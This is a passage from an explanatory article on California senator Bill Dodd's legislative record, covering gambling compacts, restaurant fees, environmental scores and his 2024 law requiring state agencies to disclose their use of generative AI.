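Dodd had more success with routine gambling legislation. Under a 1988 federal law, a tribe that wants to run casino games must first reach an agreement, called a compact, with the state. In California the governor negotiates compacts and the Legislature ratifies them. Dodd's committee held public hearings on individual compacts. The scheduled speakers at its 2018 hearing on the Elk Valley Rancheria compact were the governor's adviser on tribal negotiations, the tribe's chairman and a representative of UNITE HERE, a union of hotel, restaurant and casino workers.

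SB 931 of 2024 ratified new compacts with four tribes: the Campo and La Posta bands of Diegueño Mission Indians, the Timbisha Shoshone Tribe and the Elem Indian Colony. It also ratified amendments to compacts with the Augustine Band of Cahuilla Indians, the Picayune Rancheria of Chukchansi Indians and the Trinidad Rancheria. The law exempted the signing of these agreements and the on-reservation effects of complying with them from the state's main environmental review law. Other state and local agency projects remained subject to review.

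The Senate first passed the bill 39-0 on April 11, 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA SB931* (2024). By then the state had signed only one of the seven agreements, the La Posta compact. It signed five more in August, and lawmakers amended the bill to include them before the session ended. The early vote therefore shows that senators were willing to advance the bill, but not that they had examined all seven agreements.

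After Governor Newsom signed SB 931 in September, Dodd called it "a win for everyone" in a news release that the Carmichael Times published as *Governor Signs Sen. Dodd's Tribal Compacts Bill* (2024). He said the compacts would make tribes more self-sufficient and provide revenue and jobs for thousands of other Californians. The governor's office and the tribes had settled the terms, and Dodd's part was to get the agreements through the Legislature.

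Dodd's SB 21 of 2019 cut the minimum that a business had to brew to qualify for a brewpub-restaurant license from 200 barrels a year to 100. The license lets a restaurant that brews its own beer also sell wine and spirits. With the smallest brewing system the license allows, which makes seven barrels at a time, the change meant about 15 batches a year instead of 29. The bill also narrowed a ban on trading with beer manufacturers so that it covered only those under the same ownership.

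The law took effect immediately to give "stability and security" to brewpub-restaurants that were operating lawfully before 2019. Both the benefit and the number of businesses affected were probably small. Much of the committee's work was adjusting detailed licensing rules like these, which could determine whether a particular restaurant kept its license.

### The restaurant-fee exemption

SB 1524 of 2024 reveals more about Dodd's approach to business, because it weakened a consumer protection he had written. His SB 478 of 2023 banned businesses from advertising, displaying or offering a price that leaves out mandatory fees, other than government charges and shipping. The bill targeted drip pricing, in which a company attracts customers with a low price and adds fees before they pay. Attorney General Rob Bonta co-sponsored it, and it was to take effect on July 1, 2024.

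That May, Bonta's office announced that the ban covered restaurants. A restaurant that charged $25 for spaghetti and added a mandatory 10% fee would have to list the dish at $27.50. SB 1524 let restaurants leave the fee out of the listed price if they clearly displayed the fee and explained its purpose wherever the price appeared. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1524* (2024), the June version also exempted bars, caterers and grocery stores, but not third-party delivery platforms. Newsom signed the bill on June 29, two days before the ban began, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

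Dodd's press secretary, Paul Payne, said restaurants had stayed out of the 2023 debate because they "didn't really think it applied to them," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Restaurants may be able to keep service fees if menu shows the charges* (2024). They had some reason to think so, since a few courts had ruled that menus were not advertising under the older law, and the debate had centered on hotels, air travel and event tickets. SB 478's effect on restaurants may have surprised the industry, but it was not a drafting error. The law covered displayed prices as well as advertised ones, Dodd had said at the time that it would require full disclosure "across the board," and Bonta had named restaurants in a letter supporting it.

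The California Restaurant Association, UNITE HERE and the lieutenant governor's office co-sponsored the exemption. The union said that many service charges paid for wages, health coverage and pensions it had negotiated with employers. Dodd said that some restaurants had replaced tips with service charges to share the money with kitchen staff. He argued that if they raised menu prices instead, much of the benefit would go to servers through larger tips. Restaurants warned that higher listed prices would drive away customers and reduce workers' hours.

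The Consumer Federation of California saw no good reason to treat restaurants differently from other businesses. It argued that misleading labels made diners think that the government required certain fees or that the money went to workers, and that frustrated customers then left smaller tips. It was more sympathetic to mandatory tips that went to staff. The columnist Dan Walters (2024) wrote that the bill would let restaurants return to "bait-and-switch tactics."

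The Assembly committee's staff noted that SB 478 already let a restaurant list the $27.50 price with a note that 10% went to workers. That would have addressed the fear that diners would misunderstand higher prices, but not Dodd's point about tips. His argument about workers justified a much narrower exemption than the one he proposed in SB 1524, which covered all mandatory restaurant fees, including those for security or inflation, even if employees received none of the money.

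Consumer groups did win some changes. The federation had warned that an earlier draft would let restaurants disclose fees on an obscure sign, and the June amendments required the notice on every menu, advertisement or display that showed the price. Diners still had to work out the full price themselves, and Dodd had given the restaurant industry and its main union most of what they wanted.

### What the count of 126 laws measures

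In October 2024, Dodd's office announced that Newsom had signed his 126th bill, and said this made him the most prolific lawmaker in either house during his tenure. The news release, which the West Sacramento News-Ledger published as *Sen. Dodd Secures ‘Most Prolific’ Honors in 10 Years in Office* (2024), gave no totals for other legislators, so the ranking is his office's claim. Still, an average of more than 12 laws a year is a lot.

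The count is a reasonable measure of Dodd's skill at getting bills passed by both houses and signed by a governor. He was already reliable at this in 2017 and 2018, when Governor Brown signed 17 of his bills and vetoed none, according to California Local, which cites the Napa Valley Register. But the count gives every law the same weight, so SB 901, which affected billions of dollars in wildfire costs, counts no more than SB 21.

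The 13 laws from his final year varied in subject and scope. One required companies to provide the parts and documents needed to repair powered wheelchairs, another extended reporting on sexual harassment to all of the state's public college systems, and a third was his generative AI law. Others were local and may have been useful, but few other legislators had reason to write them. One of these allowed the state to sell Camp Coombs to Napa County for a park, and another let retired employees work longer hours for the Solano County sheriff.

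The total also includes the ban on hidden fees, the law that exempted restaurants from it, and SB 931, whose terms others had negotiated, but it leaves out any work Dodd did on other members' bills. David McCuan, a political scientist at Sonoma State University, said in the release that Dodd worked to improve problematic bills and avoided symbolic ones. His praise is relevant, though Dodd's office chose to publish it.

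### His environmental scores

California Environmental Voters, an advocacy group that scores legislators by how often they support its position on selected bills, gave Dodd 79% over his career but 59% in 2024. The group, then called the California League of Conservation Voters, had endorsed Yamada against him in 2016.

The California Environmental Voters scorecard gives these scores for each year:

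| Year | Score | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 91% | 2020 | 99% |
| 2016 | 80% | 2021 | 70% |
| 2017 | 81% | 2022 | 72% |
| 2018 | 100% | 2023 | 50% |
| 2019 | 84% | 2024 | 59% |

His average was about 89% through 2020 and 63% afterward, a large drop that the career figure doesn't show. Some of the drop may be due to the group choosing different bills each year.

The 2024 score combined committee and floor votes, then added or subtracted points. Legislators lost five points for accepting oil money in that election cycle and two for writing a bill the group opposed on hydrogen from fossil fuels. They could gain two for writing the climate bond and gain or lose one for writing other bills on the list. The group marked Dodd as having accepted oil money. By a simple count, he voted with the group on 20 of 31 votes, or about 65%, with abstentions counted against him. Subtracting the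 five points for oil money brings that figure close to his published score.

Dodd supported the climate bond, wetland protections and a bill on cleaning up idle oil wells. He voted against warning labels on gas stoves and against a bill giving local governments more power over oil and gas operations. He abstained in committee on a bill to stop utilities from spending customers' money on lobbying. The group's list did not include his 2024 laws on defensible space and cultural burning. The score is good evidence of how far he agreed with one environmental group, particularly on oil and energy, but it reflects little of his wildfire prevention work.

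### Leaving the Senate

Dodd did not run again in 2024 because of term limits. Under Proposition 28, which voters passed in 2012, new legislators can serve a total of 12 years in the Assembly, the Senate or both. Dodd had served two years in the Assembly and would complete eight in the Senate, so another four-year Senate term would have brought his total to 14. He still had enough time left for one two-year term in the Assembly.

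Dodd endorsed Rozzana Verder-Aliga, a Democratic member of the Vallejo City Council, to succeed him, but she lost in the March primary. Christopher Cabaldon, a Democrat and former mayor of West Sacramento, won the seat in November. Dodd left office on December 2, 2024, according to Ballotpedia.

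## The 2024 law on state agencies' use of generative AI

Senate Bill 896, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, was one of the last laws Dodd wrote before leaving the Senate. It covers how California's state agencies use generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, audio or other content on request. The law made parts of an executive order by Governor Newsom permanent. It also added a requirement that agencies tell people when they use generative AI to communicate with them about services or benefits.

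### Newsom's executive order

Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 on September 6, 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The order gave agencies many tasks, most with deadlines, according to the State of California's *Executive order* (2023). Within 60 days they had to report on the most promising uses of generative AI in state government and their risks. By March 2024 the state's security centers had to analyze how the technology could threaten energy infrastructure. Agencies also had to write guidelines for buying and using generative AI, list their high-risk uses, train employees and set up isolated environments, called "sandboxes," for testing AI tools.

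The order applied to agencies under the governor's authority, and a later governor could withdraw it. SB 896 wrote four of the order's tasks into law, so they would last until lawmakers or voters changed them. Those tasks were updating the report, analyzing threats to infrastructure, looking for useful applications of generative AI, and having agency lawyers consider how the technology affects the rules their agencies enforce. The guidelines, inventory, training and sandboxes still depended on the order.

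### What agencies must do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024) requires the Department of Technology to update the report on benefits and risks "as needed, to respond to significant developments," but sets no deadline. The department must also consult academics, industry experts and representatives of state employees when appropriate. The same sentence of the bill names the Department of Human Resources, the Office of Data and Innovation and the Government Operations Agency. It is unclear whether all three only guide the work or the first two share it, and analysts in the two houses interpret the sentence differently.

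The Office of Emergency Services must analyze the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including any that could cause mass casualties. The order had started with energy and asked for a plan to assess other sectors later. The law covers all critical infrastructure, but the office decides when an analysis is appropriate. The office sends the full analysis to the governor and sends the Legislature a high-level summary every year. Because the law sets no schedule for new analyses, the office could arguably meet the yearly requirement by summarizing an old one.

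In his signing message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the office had already worked with developers of the most advanced AI models to study risks to energy infrastructure, and had brought power companies together to share information about threats. He directed it to make the same assessment with water providers next and then with the communications sector, a sequence that is not in Dodd's law.

The clearest duty applies to any state agency or department that uses generative AI to communicate directly with a person about government services and benefits. The agency must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced the communication, and the law specifies where it goes:

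| Type of communication | Where the disclaimer must appear |
|---|---|
| Letters, emails and other occasional messages | Prominently at the start |
| Chatbots and other continuous online exchanges | Prominently throughout |
| Audio, such as phone calls | Spoken at the start and the end |
| Video | Prominently throughout |

The agency must also explain how to contact a human employee, or provide a link to a website that does.

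If a state benefits office uses generative AI to write a letter asking a resident for another document before it can pay a claim, the letter must begin with a prominent disclaimer. The law doesn't prescribe the wording, so "This letter was generated by AI" would probably be enough. The letter must also include instructions for reaching an employee or the address of a website that has them. The office does not have to name the AI system, describe how it used the resident's data or promise that an employee will answer within a certain time.

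The law does not define how much of a letter AI must write before the rule applies, and it has no exception for letters that an employee has checked. The rule covers only communication, so if software scored a claim and recommended rejecting it, but an employee wrote the rejection letter, SB 896 would not require the state office to mention the software. It also would not require a county welfare office to disclose that AI wrote a letter, since the rule covers only state agencies and departments.

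### What the law leaves out

SB 896 places no duties on private AI developers, unlike SB 53, California's later law on companies that build the most advanced models. *California SB 896 Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act (2024)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classifies the law as applying primarily to government. A company that sells a chatbot to a state agency may have to add a disclaimer so that the agency can meet its own legal duty.

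SB 896 also sets no penalties for agencies that leave out the disclaimer and gives residents who receive their letters no right to sue. Unlike Newsom's order, the law does not expressly rule out enforceable rights, so a court might still order an agency to comply under California's general rules on official duties. But the law has no complaint procedure and assigns nobody to check whether agencies follow the disclosure rule.

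### Dodd's first AI measures

Dodd had proposed two AI measures in 2023, before Newsom issued the order. One, Senate Concurrent Resolution 17, committed the Legislature to the principles of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, voluntary guidelines that the White House published in October 2022. The principles included protection from unsafe systems and discrimination, data privacy, notice that a system is in use, and access to a human alternative. The resolution required nothing of agencies or companies.

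An April 2024 analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee listed the resolution as being in an Assembly committee, but two other Senate analyses listed it as Resolution Chapter 135 of 2023, according to *SB 896* (2024), a page in the legislative database of the news organization CalMatters. The Judiciary Committee's entry was probably out of date, because a resolution gets a chapter number only after both houses adopt it.

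Dodd's other measure, SB 313, would have set up a state Office of Artificial Intelligence and required agencies to disclose when they used generative AI to communicate with someone and to offer that person the option of speaking to a human. The bill failed when the Senate Appropriations Committee held it on its suspense file, where the committee sets aside costly bills and decides which can proceed. Dodd brought back the disclosure rule in SB 896 without the new office.

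### How SB 896 became narrower

Dodd introduced SB 896 on January 3, 2024. His press secretary, Paul Payne, called Newsom's order a good framework and said the bill "adds specificity and makes it all state law," according to StateScoop's *California ‘AI Accountability Act’ would watch state government, urge private regulations*. That was a fair description of the first version, which reproduced most of the order and went beyond it in places. It is not true of the version Newsom signed:

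| Subject | First version, January 2024 | Final version, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decision systems | Agencies assess risks before adopting them | No requirement |
| Guidelines on buying generative AI and its effects on vulnerable communities | Agencies write and revise them | No requirement |
| High-risk uses of generative AI | Agencies list them on request | No requirement |
| Training and sandboxes | Required | No requirement |
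| Threats to infrastructure | Three state bodies analyze energy and plan for other sectors | One office analyzes all critical infrastructure |
| Disclosure to the public | Online and phone communication on any subject | Any medium, but only on services and benefits |

The Governmental Organization Committee, which Dodd chaired, heard the bill first and approved it 14-0 on April 9, with Dodd voting for it. The committee's staff suggested three modest changes: defining AI, allowing for updated versions of federal guidance, and deleting a requirement that every agency consider pilot projects by a date the bill had left blank. Dodd's chairmanship does not seem to have decided the outcome, since nobody voted against the bill in any committee or on either floor. One of its four coauthors, Assembly member Devon Mathis, was a Republican, according to LegiScan's *CA SB896* (2024).

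The first major cut, on May 16, removed the rules on automated decision systems. These are programs, with or without generative AI, that produce a score, classification or recommendation to help or replace a human decision-maker. The strictest rules would have applied to systems used for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, such as those about housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice. An agency would have had to test such a system, reduce its risks, get approval from the agency's director or a designee, and keep monitoring the system.

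The Senate Appropriations Committee recorded this cut as "Author Amendments," so Dodd at least agreed to it, but the committee did not explain the cut in its analysis. Oakland Privacy, one of the two advocacy groups that supported the bill, welcomed the narrower focus on generative AI. An existing law still required the state to keep an inventory of high-risk automated systems, but it did not require agencies to assess those systems before adopting them. The deleted rules could have mattered more to a resident waiting for a benefits decision than a label on a letter would.

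The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill in July. Its amendments gave the California Privacy Protection Agency a role in the report, guidelines and training. They also added the detailed disclaimer rules, which closely follow the language of AB 3030, another 2024 bill, according to the committee's *SB 896 (Dodd)* (2024). The July version also required a new infrastructure analysis every two years.

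The bill then ran into the same problem as SB 313, its cost. On August 7, staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee published estimates from the agencies that would carry it out. The Department of Technology expected to spend about $2.7 million in the first year and $3.9 million a year after that. The Office of Data and Innovation wanted 10 permanent positions, costing $1.74 million a year, and the privacy agency expected to need $710,000 a year. The Air Resources Board, which had a much smaller role, estimated its costs at about $2.5 million in the first year. The staff warned that the statewide total could reach tens of millions of dollars a year, at a time when California faced large budget deficits.

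The committee approved the bill on August 15 with amendments that removed most of what remained of the order. The amendments also removed the privacy agency and the two-year schedule, and limited the disclosure rule to services and benefits. The legislative record does not show who asked for these changes. Cost is the most likely reason, given the estimates published a week earlier. The committee still expected the shorter bill to have significant costs statewide.

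The disclosure rule survived the amendments better than the rest of the bill. It applied to fewer subjects, but it now covered letters and video, and agencies had to provide information about reaching a human with each communication instead of only posting it on their websites. The Assembly passed the bill 76-0 on August 26, the Senate accepted the changes 39-0 two days later, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

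### Dodd's stated views on AI

Dodd consistently argued that the state should use AI while guarding against its risks. In a July 2024 news release quoted by GovTech, he said AI had "tremendous potential to improve our lives and the functioning of government." He named risks to consumer privacy, transparency and fairness. In a statement for the Senate Judiciary Committee, he added that AI could repeat and amplify human biases. He also wanted California to remain a world leader in innovation, which fits his business-friendly approach to other subjects.

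Dodd called the bill a "first step" in his statements to the Legislature. When Newsom signed it, Dodd called it "a big step toward identifying potential problems with generative AI," according to his office's news release, which the Carmichael Times published as *Governor Signs Sen. Dodd's Generative AI Accountability Act* (2024). "First step" fits the final law better, since lawmakers had by then removed most of the requirements for finding and managing such problems.

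The law's findings mention dangers including bioterrorism and cyberattacks, but that passage closely follows Newsom's order, so it is weak evidence of Dodd's own priorities. In his statements about SB 896, Dodd discussed the government's use of AI and its effects on the public, but took no position on how companies should develop more advanced systems.

### Carrying out the law

SB 896 took effect on January 1, 2025, after the state had already done much of the work under Newsom's order. The state had published its first report on benefits and risks in November 2023 and interim guidelines for buying generative AI in March 2024. In May 2024 it announced agreements with five vendors to test AI tools for six months, paying each $1. Earlier plans for the tests included tax advice, traffic safety and helping people understand public benefits.

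The California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* also lists a July 2024 report on preparing state employees for the technology and a February 2025 guide for state agencies, *Choose Your GenAI Journey*. The guide came out after SB 896 took effect, but the agency presents it as part of the work under the order. The guide shows that the state was still promoting generative AI, but it doesn't show whether agencies were labeling their messages.

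A summary by the California Air Resources Board describes the duties to update the report and to consider buying AI tools, but it does not mention the disclaimer, which is the part of the law the public is most likely to encounter. The summary is short, so the omission does not prove that the board ignores the rule.

Compliance is hard for outsiders to measure because the law does not require agencies to count their AI-generated messages or report how they label them. It also does not require the state to publish the infrastructure analysis or its yearly summary. A resident who receives an unlabeled letter may be unable to tell that AI wrote it.
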